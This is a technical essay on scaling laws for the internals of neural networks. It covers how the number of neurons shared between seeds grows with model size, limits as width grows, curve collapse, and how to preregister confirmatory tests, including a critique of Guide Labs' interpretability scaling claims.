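1. Rank the features from most to least important. The importance of feature r, meaning how much the network gains from reading it cleanly, is proportional to r^(−β), with β greater than 1.
2. Give each feature an isolation score s. This is the variance that the feature causes in its most dedicated neuron, divided by the variance from everything else.
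3. Value each feature's isolation at r^(−β)·log(1 + s). The logarithm reflects diminishing returns, since cleaning up an already clean signal removes little uncertainty.
4. Limit the total isolation to κN, where N is the number of neurons and κ is a constant. The limit grows with N because the total variance of the activations does.
5. Choose the scores that give the highest total value.

At the optimum, a little extra isolation is worth the same for every feature that has any, so r^(−β)/(1 + s) is the same for all of them. If r₀ is the rank at which isolation reaches zero, then

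s = (r₀/r)^β − 1.

Adding up these scores gives approximately r₀^β/(β − 1). This total has to equal κN, so r₀ grows as N^(1/β). Two networks share a neuron for a feature if its isolation exceeds a threshold τ, which is true up to rank r₀·(1 + τ)^(−1/β). The number of shared neurons therefore also grows as N^(1/β).

The exponent is below 1 because most of a larger network's extra capacity goes to making the important features cleaner. With β = 2, for example, doubling the number of shared neurons requires four times as many neurons in total.

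### The exponent is fitted, not predicted

Dravid and colleagues assume that importance follows a power law, as several theories of loss do, and try values of β from 1.5 to 3 in simulations, but they do not measure β. The measured exponents of 0.5 to 0.7 would imply a β between 1.4 and 2, but this calculates β from the exponents it is meant to explain. Without a separate value for β, the model requires only that the exponent lie between 0 and 1.

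The form of the law also depends on how importance is assumed to fall with rank. If it fell exponentially, as e^(−cr), the same calculation would make r₀ grow as (ln N)/c, and the number of shared neurons would rise logarithmically. The logarithmic curve was the only one that failed to fit the Pythia counts. If the rest of the model is right, this is evidence against an exponential fall in importance.

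In the simulations, Dravid and colleagues gave artificial neurons the isolation scores from the formula and then ran their matching procedure. The fitted exponents came within about 0.05 of 1/β. This is good evidence that the procedure can find isolated features, but not that trained networks divide their capacity in this way. When the researchers tested real models and accepted matches among each neuron's k closest counterparts instead of only the closest, the counts rose but the exponents stayed in a narrow range. This fits one prediction of the theoretical model, that a looser threshold changes the constant but not the exponent.

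The model's own formulas suggest how to measure β independently. If two networks isolate a feature equally well, the expected correlation between their neurons for it is ρ = s/(1 + s). Substituting the formula for s gives

1 − ρ = (r/r₀)^β.

A researcher could sort the matched pairs from best to worst and plot 1 − ρ against rank on log-log axes, where the slope would be β. One pair of models would be enough, and the matching procedure already calculates the correlations. A slope near 1.46 would predict the exponent of 0.68 found across Pythia sizes, while a slope of 2.5 would predict 0.40 and contradict the theoretical model. Two seeds of the same model would be the best pair, because tokenization differences between model families would lower even the highest correlations.

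Since r₀^β is proportional to N in large networks, doubling the number of neurons should halve 1 − ρ at every rank, whatever the value of β.

### Whether shared neurons become more selective

The model also predicts that the average isolation of shared neurons grows as N^((β−1)/β), while the other neurons become more mixed. The exponents for the count and the average isolation should therefore sum to 1. If the count grows as N^0.68, average isolation should grow as N^0.32, or 3.5-fold as the number of neurons grows 50-fold.

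Dravid and colleagues tested only the direction of this prediction, because they measured proxies for isolation. In language models, they measured how strongly each neuron's output weights favour a few particular tokens. In Pythia, OPT and Qwen2.5, the average rose with model size for shared neurons and stayed low for other neurons. In vision models, they showed GPT-5.4 the 20 images that most activated a neuron and asked whether a single visual feature explained them. The share of neurons that passed rose with model size among shared neurons and fell among the others. To check GPT-5.4's reliability, they had it predict which of ten new images would activate a neuron. It was right 79% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

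The image result goes further than the model does. In the model, the share of shared neurons with isolation above a level s′, where s′ is at least τ, is

[(1 + τ)/(1 + s′)]^(1/β),

which doesn't depend on N. Average isolation rises because the few most important features become extremely clean, while the median shared neuron stays the same. If GPT-5.4 applied a fixed standard, the share that passed should have been level across sizes. One possible explanation is that matching becomes stricter in larger models, since each match has to beat more competitors. But τ would then rise with N, and the count would no longer grow exactly as N^(1/β). For the language models, reporting the median as well as the average would show whether typical neurons change.

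Other experiments support the theoretical model's assumptions more loosely. Disabling the 2,672 shared neurons in Pythia-160M hurt its predictions far more than disabling the same number of other neurons from the same layers, which fits the idea that shared neurons carry important features. In larger Pythia and Qwen2.5 models, shared neurons respond more often to code and mathematics, as they should if the extra neurons represent rarer features. However, the theoretical model leaves out training, so it can't explain why DINOv3 breaks the pattern.

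### Exponents from the statistics of language

A theory can avoid fitting its exponent to the result if it gets its inputs from somewhere else. Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, do this for the loss. Their theory predicts how fast the loss falls as the amount of training text grows, when model size is not the limiting factor. It uses two properties of the text:

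- Words far apart tell us less about each other. The correlation between tokens n positions apart falls as n^(−b).
- More context makes the next token easier to predict, with diminishing returns. The uncertainty that remains after n tokens of context approaches its minimum as n^(−γ).

In a sample of P tokens, random noise in the measured correlations is about P^(−1/2). A model can detect a correlation at distance n only if n^(−b) is larger than this noise, so the longest useful context grows as P^(1/(2b)). Putting this distance into the second property gives

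loss − minimum loss ∝ P^(−γ/(2b)).

For TinyStories, a collection of short stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, Cagnetta and colleagues measured γ = 0.325 and b = 0.88. The predicted exponent is γ/(2b), or 0.185 ± 0.013. For a collection of Wikipedia articles, the prediction is 0.141 ± 0.025. They then trained transformers on increasing amounts of each text and found exponents compatible with both predictions over most of the range.

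The inputs depend partly on the trained models. Counting how often long passages occur is infeasible, so the researchers estimated γ from the losses of the model trained on the most text. But the estimate uses how that one model's loss changes with context length, while the prediction is about how loss changes with the amount of training data. Several architectures also gave similar values of γ, as expected if γ is a property of the text.

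The predictions still depend on some of the researchers' choices. In the Wikipedia text, correlations fall at one rate up to about 32 tokens and at another beyond that, and the researchers used the short-range rate because it covers the contexts their models could use. The difference between the two predicted exponents is only about 1.6 times its standard error, so the experiment is better evidence for the general size of the exponents than for the predicted difference between texts.

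Unlike the shared-neuron model, this theory predicts a specific number. But it describes how the loss changes with the amount of data, not how a model's internals change with model size. The useful context in these experiments was a few tens of tokens, far less than current models use. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026), a broader review, cites this result as progress but concludes that no framework can yet reliably predict exponents for the loss in advance across realistic settings.

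### When two mechanisms give the same exponent

Even a correct prediction doesn't identify the mechanism if another theory makes the same prediction. *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* estimates that the part of the loss due to limited depth falls as depth^(−1.2 ± 0.3). Two explanations predict an exponent of −1, which is consistent with this estimate. Each layer may make a similar, noisy estimate, so that adding layers averages out the errors. Or the layers may be small steps along a smooth path, which more layers follow more accurately.

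The paper separates these explanations in small networks that learn to imitate a deeper one. When the deeper network's layers followed a smooth path, the exponent was near 1 early in training but rose to about 3 with more training. With an exponent of 3, quadrupling the depth would divide this part of the loss by 64 instead of 4. Successive steps along a smooth path would point in similar directions, but in real language models the changes made by neighbouring layers are only weakly correlated, which favours averaging. Here the researcher learns more from measuring this correlation than from estimating the exponent more precisely.

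### Limits as width grows

Some theories explain why an observable should stop changing. In a very wide layer, each neuron contributes little, and the network's behaviour depends on averages over many neurons. If these averages settle down as the width n increases, an observable should follow

O(n) = O∞ + c/n^p,

where O∞ is its value in an infinitely wide network. In standard calculations, the average over seeds differs from the limit by an amount proportional to 1/n, so p = 1. A single seed also fluctuates around that average by an amount proportional to 1/√n.

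This formula gives a test that doesn't require knowing O∞. Each time the width doubles, the change in the observable should be 2^(−p) times the previous change. Suppose an observable is 0.600, 0.650, 0.675 and 0.6875 at widths of 512, 1,024, 2,048 and 4,096. Each change is half the previous one, so p = 1 and the limit is 0.700. The formula then predicts 0.69375 at a width of 8,192. An observable that grows with the logarithm of width would instead change by the same amount at every doubling.

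The changes soon become hard to measure. If the measurement has a standard deviation of 0.01 across seeds, estimating the last change, 0.0125, with a standard error of 0.003 takes more than 20 seeds at each width. Averaging many narrow networks can't replace a wider one, because it removes only the random part of the error. *Feature-Learning Networks Are Consistent Across Widths At Realistic Scales* found that combining the outputs of several narrow networks still gave worse predictions than a single wide network.

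That 2023 paper compared losses, activations, attention patterns and predictions in networks of increasing width, and found that the differences shrank as width increased. The loss curves nearly coincided from a width of about 128 on a set of small images, about 512 on a harder image set, and about 4,000 on Wikipedia text. Many of the differences were measured relative to the widest network, so they shrink to zero at that width even if the observable has no limit. The paper's comparisons of successive widths are better evidence of a limit.

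On the two harder tasks, the final loss followed the formula with an R² above 0.99, but p depended on the task and clearly differed from the predicted value of 1. The results support a limit for the loss but contradict the simplest theory of how networks approach it. The width needed for agreement also increased with training time. The paper makes no claim about what happens when training time and width grow together, as they usually do in practice.

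The limit also depends on how the developer adjusts training settings to width. Simon and colleagues describe one case in which the scale of the final layer's weights falls as 1/√n, where n is the width, and the internal activations of a very wide network hardly change during training. Internal observables then keep their random starting values at every large width, so they are constant across these widths even though the network has learned no new features. In their second case, the scale falls as 1/n, the activations do change, and the network can learn features. The 2023 paper used a recipe of this second type. Networks can also be made infinitely deep in two ways, which lead to different solutions.

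Many theorists believe that real networks are noisy, finite approximations to infinite ones. Simon and colleagues call this the Discretization Hypothesis and note that nobody has yet made it precise or proved it. It would explain in general why some observables should be conserved, but it doesn't predict which ones or at what model size they settle.

The theory of wide networks and the capacity model predict different exponents for shared neurons. In the wide limit, the neurons in a layer behave like independent draws from one distribution, which is the same for every seed. The fraction of neurons in two such networks that are each other's closest match should settle near a constant, so the number of matches would grow in proportion to N, with an exponent of 1. In the capacity model, the exponent stays at 1/β because the model assumes there are always more features than neurons. The slope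 across the three six-layer Pythia models, which differ mainly in width, was 0.78. Training much wider versions for the same time would show whether the exponent rises towards 1.

### Curves that fall together

Physicists often use curve collapse to test theories of how a system's behaviour depends on its size. A magnet, for example, loses its magnetisation above a critical temperature T_c. As the temperature approaches T_c, atoms align in larger and larger patches. A small sample starts to behave differently from a large one when the patches are about as big as the small sample. The behaviour depends on the size of the patches relative to the sample, so physicists use this ratio to work out how to rescale the axes. In the two-dimensional Ising model, a standard simplified magnet, they plot M·L^(1/8) against (T − T_c)·L, where M is the magnetisation, T the temperature and L the side of the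 sample. Near T_c, large samples of different sizes fall on one curve. This is called finite-size scaling. The exponents of L (1/8 and 1) and the value of T_c come from exact calculations, so physicists don't fit any parameters to make the curves match.

*Local and Global Regimes of Geometric Complexity in Language Model Representations* (Osman, Baroni and Macocco, 2026) reports a curve collapse in language models that also needs no fitted parameters. The quantity measured is intrinsic dimension, the number of independent directions in which a set of activations varies. In d dimensions, the number of points within a distance R grows as R^d, so the k-th nearest neighbour is about 2^(1/d) times as far away as the (k/2)-th. The ratio of these distances gives an estimate of d.

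Each of their datasets had 10,000 passages ending in a noun, with m passages for each noun. Activations for the same noun usually lie close together. Each passage shares its noun with only m − 1 others, so both neighbours can come from the same noun if k is less than m, but both must come from other nouns if k/2 is at least m. The estimate should therefore switch from measuring variety within one noun to measuring variety among nouns as k/m goes from 1 to 2.

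The researchers used six values of k from 16 to 512. When they plotted dimension against k/m in Qwen3-8B, the six curves overlapped and changed where the argument predicts. The curves were noisier in the last layer, where the assumption behind the argument also holds less well. In the datasets with the most nouns, only 20 to 40% of the nearest m − 1 neighbours in the final layers had the same noun, whereas nearly all did in earlier layers.

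This collapse is across neighbourhood sizes, not model sizes. Osman and colleagues saw the same pattern in other models, including four sizes of Pythia, but a switch at the same k/m follows from counting passages wherever nouns form clusters. The counting argument determines where the switch occurs but not the dimension on either side, so it gives no reason to expect the dimension to stay constant as models grow. It does help researchers avoid a false comparison. Nouns had a higher dimension than prepositions in ordinary text, but a lower one when both groups had 25 words with 400 passages each.

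The collapse of loss curves that Qiu and colleagues found in 2025 does compare model sizes. They explain it with a common formula for the loss, in which t is the amount of training data, p is now the number of parameters, and the units absorb the constants:

L = L₀ + t^(−μ) + p^(−ν).

At the training length that uses compute best, the last two terms have a fixed ratio. After subtracting L₀ and dividing by the final value, the loss at a fraction x of training is

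(ν·x^(−μ) + μ)/(ν + μ).

Model size has cancelled out. This explains the collapse when the learning rate is constant, and a model of noise in training extends this to other learning-rate schedules. The theory determines only the form, and Qiu and colleagues estimated the numbers, L₀ and the best training length, from the same kind of runs. The collapse also depends on the training length. In models trained on chess games, the best length grew as p^1.02, and using p^1.2 instead visibly separated the curves.

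Qiu and colleagues divided each loss curve by its own final value when they compared model sizes, but not when they calculated the spread between seeds. This division cancels noise that persists through the run. They acknowledge that dividing by the average final loss instead would raise the spread between sizes to about the spread between seeds. The curves are therefore about as similar across sizes as across seeds, which is still strong evidence of a common shape over this eightfold range.

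### How rescaling can force a collapse

If a researcher can stretch each curve freely along both axes, any set of single-peaked curves can be made to agree on the position and height of the peak. With five models, this takes eight adjustable numbers, four for each axis. A law that sets the stretching factors as powers of model size has only two.

Making all the curves end at the same point has a similar effect. The curves x^(−0.3) and x^(−0.4) both equal 1 at x = 1. They differ by only 7% at x = 0.5 and 26% at x = 0.1, although one exponent is a third larger than the other. Close agreement near the end of training is therefore weak evidence, and the early part of the curves is more informative.

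Another difficulty is that curves that are straight lines on log-log axes collapse perfectly under many combinations of scaling factors, because stretching x^(−a) horizontally has the same effect as stretching it vertically by a suitable amount. Identifying the right combination requires bends or other features in the curves. Cagnetta and colleagues checked for this problem by varying the exponents in their collapse, which compares the loss after different lengths of context. For most models, the curves separated when the exponents moved outside the measured range. For a Llama-style model trained on TinyStories, however, the collapse looked better with b between 0.6 and 0.7 than with the measured 0.88.

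| Collapse | What differs between the curves | Where the scaling factors come from |
|---|---|---|
| Osman and colleagues, intrinsic dimension | Neighbourhood size | Counting, with nothing fitted |
| Cagnetta and colleagues, loss | Context length | Two exponents measured separately |
| Qiu and colleagues, loss | Model size | L₀ and training length fitted to the losses, with the endpoint fixed |

The capacity model implies a collapse of an internal quantity across model sizes. Let u be a matched pair's rank divided by the number of shared neurons, so that u = 1 for the weakest pair that counts as shared. The predicted correlation is then

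ρ = 1 − u^β/(1 + τ).

Model size does not appear in this formula, so a plot of correlation against u should give the same curve at every size without stretching. If the curve rose with model size, typical shared neurons would be getting cleaner, as the image judgments suggest. The derivation of the power law would then need a threshold that changes with size.

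## A confirmatory experiment on models not used to find the pattern

Researchers can test a predicted pattern in new models, even without a theory to explain it. In a confirmatory test, they state the result they expect and fix the observable, the analysis and the criterion for failure before they measure the models. The shared-neuron counts from five sizes of Pythia are a good example because Dravid and colleagues published both the counts and the matching code.

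Suppose the claim is that, in transformers trained to predict text, the number of neurons shared by two seeds of one model grows as N^0.68, where N is the number of neurons in the model. This claim is specific enough that a count from one new pair of models could contradict it.

### Freezing the measurement

The researcher first publishes the matching code with its hash, a short string that changes if anyone alters a single character of the file. In the registration, the researcher also has to specify the text sample, the checkpoints and the definition of a neuron. In many newer models, each MLP channel multiplies two activations, so the definition has to specify whether a neuron is one of the factors or their product.

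For example, *Bellman Language Models* (2026), a paper on AI agents for telecom support, committed seven registrations to a public repository, each with an analysis plan, any forecasts, and the frozen files or their hashes. GitHub's records confirm when each one arrived. The paper recorded its other registrations only locally, which is weaker evidence because outsiders can't check the dates.

Before opening any new models, the researcher runs the frozen code on an old pair. It should reproduce the published count of 5,178 matches for the 410-million-parameter models, and if it doesn't, the test is void. *Natural Ungrokking* (2026), a study of which rules survive a model's training, labelled a prediction "unscoreable" when a validity check failed, rather than counting it as a pass or a failure. Setting the check in advance also stops researchers from blaming the instrument only after they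 see an unwelcome result.

### Choosing the confirmation models

The five Pythia sizes, with 3,072 to 98,304 neurons, form the discovery set. The confirmation set needs larger models and models from at least one new family.

| Confirmation models | What they test | What is still needed |
|---|---|---|
| Two seeds of Pythia-12B (737,280 neurons) | A larger size in the same family | A second training run |
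| Delphi models at two compute budgets, three seeds each | A new family | Nothing |
| Two shapes with equal parameter counts, two seeds each | Which size axis matters | New training runs |
| Untrained copies of all of these | Whether training produces the pattern | Nothing |

Training one more seed of the whole Pythia suite would have cost about $400,000, based on Biderman and colleagues' cost estimate. The 12-billion-parameter model uses about half of that compute, so a second seed of that model alone would have cost roughly $200,000 at 2023 prices.

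Delphi, an open suite of models from the Marin project, has a different architecture and training data from Pythia. According to *Meta Models* (2026), it includes three seeds each at 10²¹ and 10²² training operations. The constant in the power law may differ in a new family, so the registered prediction should concern the ratio between the two sizes. If the larger models have twice as many neurons, they should share 2^0.68, or about 1.6, times as many. If each average count is uncertain by 8%, the estimated exponent has a standard error of 0.08·√2/ln 2, or about 0.16, so the researcher could distinguish growth from no growth, but not an exponent of 0.5 from one of 0.7.

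Comparing the two shapes separates the effect of neuron count from that of parameter count. In a standard transformer, each layer has 4·width neurons and about 12·width² parameters, so the number of neurons is about the number of parameters divided by 3·width. A model half as wide with the same number of parameters therefore has twice as many neurons. The narrower model should have 1.6 times as many shared neurons if their number depends on neuron count, and the same number if it depends on parameter count.

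Training data needs some variation too. Kricheli, Reid and colleagues (2026), in *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation*, point out that many scaling studies train all their models at one or a few ratios of tokens to parameters. Suppose a quantity depends on parameters P and tokens D as A·P^(−α) + B·D^(−α), and every model has D = k·P. The sum is then

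(A + B·k^(−α))·P^(−α),

so the data reveal only the combined constant, and a model trained at another ratio may miss the prediction. Kricheli and colleagues show that the fit is already badly determined when the two exponents are nearly equal, as they often are in practice. A confirmation set whose models all share one ratio would leave this weakness undetected.

Confirmation models can also run out, because a model that has influenced the claim can no longer be used to test it. *Bellman Language Models* kept 495 tasks in reserve and drew successive test sets from them. After two draws, only one kind of task was left, so the later sets tested less than the earlier ones. *Natural Ungrokking* trained three extra seeds and set them aside for a later replication without evaluating, inspecting or plotting them.

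### Predicting the count at 737,280 neurons

The five-point fit predicts about 22,500 matches between two seeds of Pythia-12B. On a logarithmic scale, the 95% prediction interval extends on each side by

t·s·√[1 + 1/n + (x₀ − x̄)²/S],

where t is the multiplier for three degrees of freedom (3.18), s is the scatter around the line (0.112), n is the number of sizes, and x₀ is the logarithm of the new neuron count. The mean and the sum of squared deviations of the original log counts are x̄ and S. With the numbers filled in, this is 3.18 × 0.112 × √(1 + 0.20 + 1.95), or 0.63. The interval therefore runs from 22,500/e^0.63 to 22,500·e^0.63, or about 12,000 to 42,000 matches. Most of its width comes from the third term, because a small error in the slope grows with distance from the original data.

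The researcher can then register that the prediction fails if the count is below 12,000 or above 42,000. A severe prediction is one that would probably fail if the claim were false, so the researcher should also work out what rival claims predict. The first four power laws in the next table pass through the centre of the five original points.

| Rival | Matches predicted | Inside the interval? |
|---|---|---|
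| Exponent 1/2 | 11,000 | No, narrowly |
| Exponent 2/3 | 21,000 | Yes |
| Exponent 3/4 | 29,000 | Yes |
| Exponent 1 | 76,000 | No |
| Exponent 1 from the largest measured size onwards | 39,000 | Yes |
| Power of the logarithm | 15,800 | Yes |
| Saturating curve | 6,900 | No |

A count inside the interval would be consistent with any exponent from 0.52 to 0.85. If the slope changes at the largest size measured so far, the exponent beyond that size could be anywhere from 0.42 to 1.04. Such a count would be strong evidence against an early ceiling and against growth in proportion to neuron count from the start. But if the true curve were the power of the logarithm, with the same scatter, the power law would still pass about 99% of the time.

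More data would narrow the interval. The next table assumes that the prediction stays at 22,500 and the scatter at 0.112.

| Data | New models to train | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original five sizes, one pair each | 1 | 12,000 to 42,000 |
| Plus one pair at 1.4 billion parameters | 2 | 14,400 to 35,200 |
| Plus pairs at 1, 1.4, 2.8 and 6.9 billion | 5 | 16,500 to 30,700 |
| Original five sizes, five pairs each | 1 | 17,100 to 29,700 |
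| The same, and an average of five pairs at 12 billion | 9 | 18,700 to 27,000 |

Only the last design excludes an exponent of 3/4 while keeping 2/3. The fourth design is the most efficient, because PolyPythias already has enough seeds at the five small sizes. But the last two rows assume that all the scatter comes from seeds and none from the models' shapes.

The formula also assumes that the line stays straight. *Conformalized Scaling Laws* (Bukkapatnam and Karuturi) found that, in a simulation based on Pythia-like data, ordinary 95% intervals had a joint coverage of only 61% at sizes beyond the fitted range. Some shortfall is expected, because joint coverage normally requires the value at every new size to fall within its interval, and three correct and independent 95% intervals would all contain their values only 86% of the time. The rest of the shortfall suggests that the intervals were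 too narrow.

Their alternative, conformal prediction, sets the interval's width from the errors on a separate group of calibration models. It reached 89.7% coverage against a target of 90%. A study with only five sizes can't use this method, because a finite 95% conformal interval needs at least 19 calibration models. The usual guarantee also assumes that errors on the new models resemble errors on the calibration models, which is uncertain for larger sizes. Registering the predictions of several well-fitting curves alongside the main one is more practical for a small study. Mlodozeniec and Frei's bounds cover the same uncertainty within a single form of curve.

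If the experiment tests several predictions, the failure rule has to account for all of them together. With three independent predictions, using a 98.3% interval for each would limit the chance that any of them fails when the claim is correct to about 5%.

### What each outcome would leave standing

The researcher measures all the confirmation models, runs the untrained controls and publishes the counts whether or not they support the claim. Agreeing beforehand on what each possible result would mean for the claim makes it harder to replace the claim with a weaker one after seeing the results.

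| Outcome | Verdict | Claim that survives |
|---|---|---|
| Holds in larger sizes and a new family, but not in untrained networks | Supported | The law holds in trained models over the tested sizes and families |
| Holds in new sizes but not in new families | The general law fails | A law for Pythia's recipe, up to 737,280 neurons |
| Holds in untrained networks too | Not evidence of learning | A fact about geometry or the matching rule, useful as a baseline |
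| Holds on only one size axis | Fails for "size" in general | A law in neurons, say, but not in parameters |
| Drifts, but within the margin | Constant enough for the stated purpose | Constancy to within that margin, over the tested range |
| Fails outright in larger models of the same family | Rejected | A description of the original five sizes |
| Fails a validity check, or gives too wide an interval | No verdict | The original claim, no better supported than before |

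The fifth row applies to an observable or exponent claimed to be constant, with the equivalence margin fixed in advance.

The registration also has to state which models the claim covers. Dravid and colleagues already know that DINOv3 doesn't follow the trend, and they suggest this is because it was trained with constraints on its intermediate representations. The registered claim could exclude models trained this way, and the experiment could then test the explanation on another such model. Excluding DINOv3 only because it doesn't fit would leave no rule for deciding which other failures count against the claim.

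A confirmatory experiment also needs a rule for near misses. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) registered a predicted range for each of 12 tasks before testing function vectors, which are activation directions that stand for a task. On every task, the average result across six models was above the range. For turning words into their past tense, for example, the range was 0.35 to 0.55 and the result was 0.91. The paper counted six predictions as false and the other six as partially confirmed, because those results were only slightly too high. But the results were too high on all 12 tasks, which suggests that the forecasts shared an error.

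A registered test can also give different results in different model families. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) looked for cues in interpretability test data that reveal the right answer without the explanation. Using decision rules written in advance, it found that a cue based on position reappeared in 500 further features of GPT-2 but not in Gemma. This matches the second row of the table, and it narrows the finding without making the GPT-2 result false.

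Long extrapolations can succeed when the recipe stays fixed. Marin's *About Delphi* describes a registered forecast of the final loss of a model with 25 billion parameters. The forecast used 300 times less compute than training the model, and came within 0.2% of the result. *Meta Models* puts the average error of the team's forecasts at 0.018 nats (the usual unit of loss) across the seven held-out runs. A Chinchilla law fitted to the smaller runs was off by 0.149 nats on average, so the shared recipe alone doesn't explain the success. The method proposed in *Meta Models* was off by only 0.009 nats, but it was tested on runs that had already finished. Loss is also easier to forecast than most internal observables, since researchers measure it on very large amounts of text and already know a good deal about its form.

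### Two failed predictions about small transformers

A 2026 forum post shows how registration can change a hypothesis about model internals. Its author trained transformers with 0.27 to 13 million parameters on seven kinds of data, including board games, music and flight paths. The author hypothesized that a model's residual stream contains a feature if and only if predicting the next token requires it.

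For two of the seven kinds of data, the author committed numerical predictions to a public repository before training the models. The first kind was paths through a maze. Predicting the next step requires the current position and the goal, but not the starting cell. The author therefore predicted that a probe for the starting cell would score at most 0.10 higher on a trained model than on an untrained one. The scores were 0.20 and 0.05, a difference of 0.15, so the prediction failed.

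The author then proposed a weaker hypothesis, called carry-through, that attention copies information from distinct positions in the input to later layers, whether or not the model needs it. The author predicted that, in records of web requests, a probe would find the size of the first request, because it appears at one position. The probe would not find a running count of large responses, because the model would have to compute it from many positions.

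The first prediction succeeded, with an advantage of 0.17 over the untrained network, and the second failed, with an advantage of 0.29. Because the running count is correlated with position in the sequence, the author added controls for position afterwards, but the advantage was still 0.22. The author kept carry-through but gave up the broader claim that usefulness for prediction determines what a model represents.

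The post says carry-through passed two tests out of two, but only the request-size prediction tested it on new data, because the idea came from the maze result. The author gives the surviving claim roughly a 40% chance of passing the next adversarial test and acknowledges that it may only restate the residual stream's known role in carrying information forward.

The study didn't vary model size within a task, so it provides no evidence about conserved observables, but it is useful as an example of the method. Before the maze test, an existing result on music had seemed to support the original hypothesis. Because the author fixed a threshold in advance, they couldn't reinterpret the maze result as a weak form of absence.

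### Guide Labs' scaling laws for interpretability

Guide Labs' *Interpretability Has Scaling Laws* (2026), published in August, reports a larger test involving held-out sizes. The company sells an architecture with a concept module between the transformer and its output. The module expresses the model's internal state as a sum of 33,000 labelled concepts, further concepts that the model discovers, and a remainder. It gives the company four measurements:

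- Concept loss measures errors in detecting labelled concepts.
- Independence loss measures the overlap between labelled and discovered concepts.
- Concept contribution is the share of a prediction that passes through concepts.
- Concept alignment is a language model's rating, from 1 to 5, of how well each concept's favoured words match its label.

Guide Labs trained two families over three orders of magnitude of compute. One predicts the next token, and the other is a diffusion model, which fills in masked tokens. For each metric, the company fitted

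m(C) = e ± A·C^(−β),

where C is training compute and e is the value that the metric approaches. It also fitted a second form with separate terms for parameters and tokens. It then extrapolated both forms to Steerling-8B, a diffusion model with 8 billion parameters.

| Metric | Better when | Predicted from compute | Predicted from parameters and tokens | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept loss | Lower | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
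| Independence loss | Lower | 2.16 | 0.62 | 1.55 |
| Concept contribution | Higher | 0.915 | 0.844 | 0.876 |
| Concept alignment | Higher | 3.87 | 3.97 | 3.77 |

The company checked all four extrapolations, but only in the diffusion family. It had fits for the next-token family but no 8-billion-parameter model to compare them with, so the evidence that the laws extend to larger models comes from one model in one family.

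Guide Labs says that three metrics were close to their predictions and that the fourth, independence loss, was better than predicted. That is true only of the compute-only fit. Under the fit with parameters and tokens, which the company presents as the finer law, independence loss was two and a half times the predicted value, which is worse. This fit explained more of the variation among the small diffusion models for every metric, with R² between 0.88 and 0.94, but its predictions for Steerling-8B were further off than the compute-only fit's for independence loss and alignment.

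It is hard to judge whether a prediction was close unless the margin was fixed beforehand. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* reports that the compute-only prediction for concept loss was within 0.0004 of the measured value, but that margin is about a fifth of the value itself. The company's interactive chart shows a loss of 0.0023 for a model with 1.2 billion parameters trained on 20 billion tokens, so a forecast of no change from that model would also have been close. Every registered extrapolation should have to be more accurate than a no-change forecast.

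Training pushes three of the metrics in the desired direction. Concept loss and independence loss are training losses, and a third loss penalizes a large remainder, which raises concept contribution. I would expect all three metrics to improve with more training. Alignment is the most informative metric because no loss targets it directly, and it was below both predictions. The company has an interest in showing that its architecture becomes more interpretable with scale, but it published the missed predictions in detail, so readers can check the claim.

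Training data is also a confounder, because the small models were trained on real web text, while Steerling-8B was also trained on synthetic text, code and mathematics. The predictions came from fits that left out Steerling-8B, so this is a held-out comparison, but the company doesn't present it as registered in advance. An ordinary transformer has no concept module, so the four laws can't be tested outside this architecture. At present they could support at most a claim about one recipe, which corresponds to the second row of the table of verdicts.

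### Objections and cheaper tests

Few groups can train the largest models, and companies keep many of them closed. Training is the main obstacle for outsiders, because measuring takes much less compute. Dravid and colleagues report that matching two models of around 30 billion parameters takes about 24 hours on eight graphics cards. A company with a closed model could run the frozen code and publish only the count and the controls. Outsiders would not need the weights, but they would have to trust the company or an independent evaluator with access.

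Researchers can also hold out models they already have. A power law fitted to the four smallest Pythia sizes predicts 6,700 matches for the fifth, with an interval of 3,600 to 12,400. The actual count of 5,178 falls within the interval, but the interval is so wide that this is a weak test. The prediction is also 29% too high, which is consistent with the earlier sign that the curve flattens.

Another test that takes few resources is to fit the pattern without some model families, then predict the results for those families. *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (2025) did this for benchmark scores. Its predictions were slightly worse than those of a simpler law based on compute and family. Comparing only how well the two fit known models might not have revealed this. Tests on existing data are still less convincing than registered ones if the researcher has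 already seen the results.

Registration needn't restrict the search for candidate observables, since it applies only to the final test. This addresses a second objection, that registration slows exploration. The forum post's author found that writing a prediction file took very little effort, and *Natural Ungrokking* allowed changes to its frozen plan as dated amendments. The greater burden is that researchers have to leave some models unexamined while they explore. Researchers can also still register easy predictions, so readers need to check which rival hypotheses the test could have excluded.

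Finally, a new architecture or training method can end any regularity. The agreement between vision and language models, for example, stopped following its earlier trend in newer models. No confirmation set can rule this out, so researchers can't confirm a claim about all future networks. They can test a claim about transformers trained on next-token prediction. Trott's proposal to ask what kinds of function make a mechanism likely to recur could help them decide which models the claim should cover. They should list the conditions in the registration, such as the training objective, the type of MLP and the range of tokens per parameter. If a new model meets all of these conditions and its measurement still falls outside the interval, the result counts against the claim, even if the model is novel in other ways.
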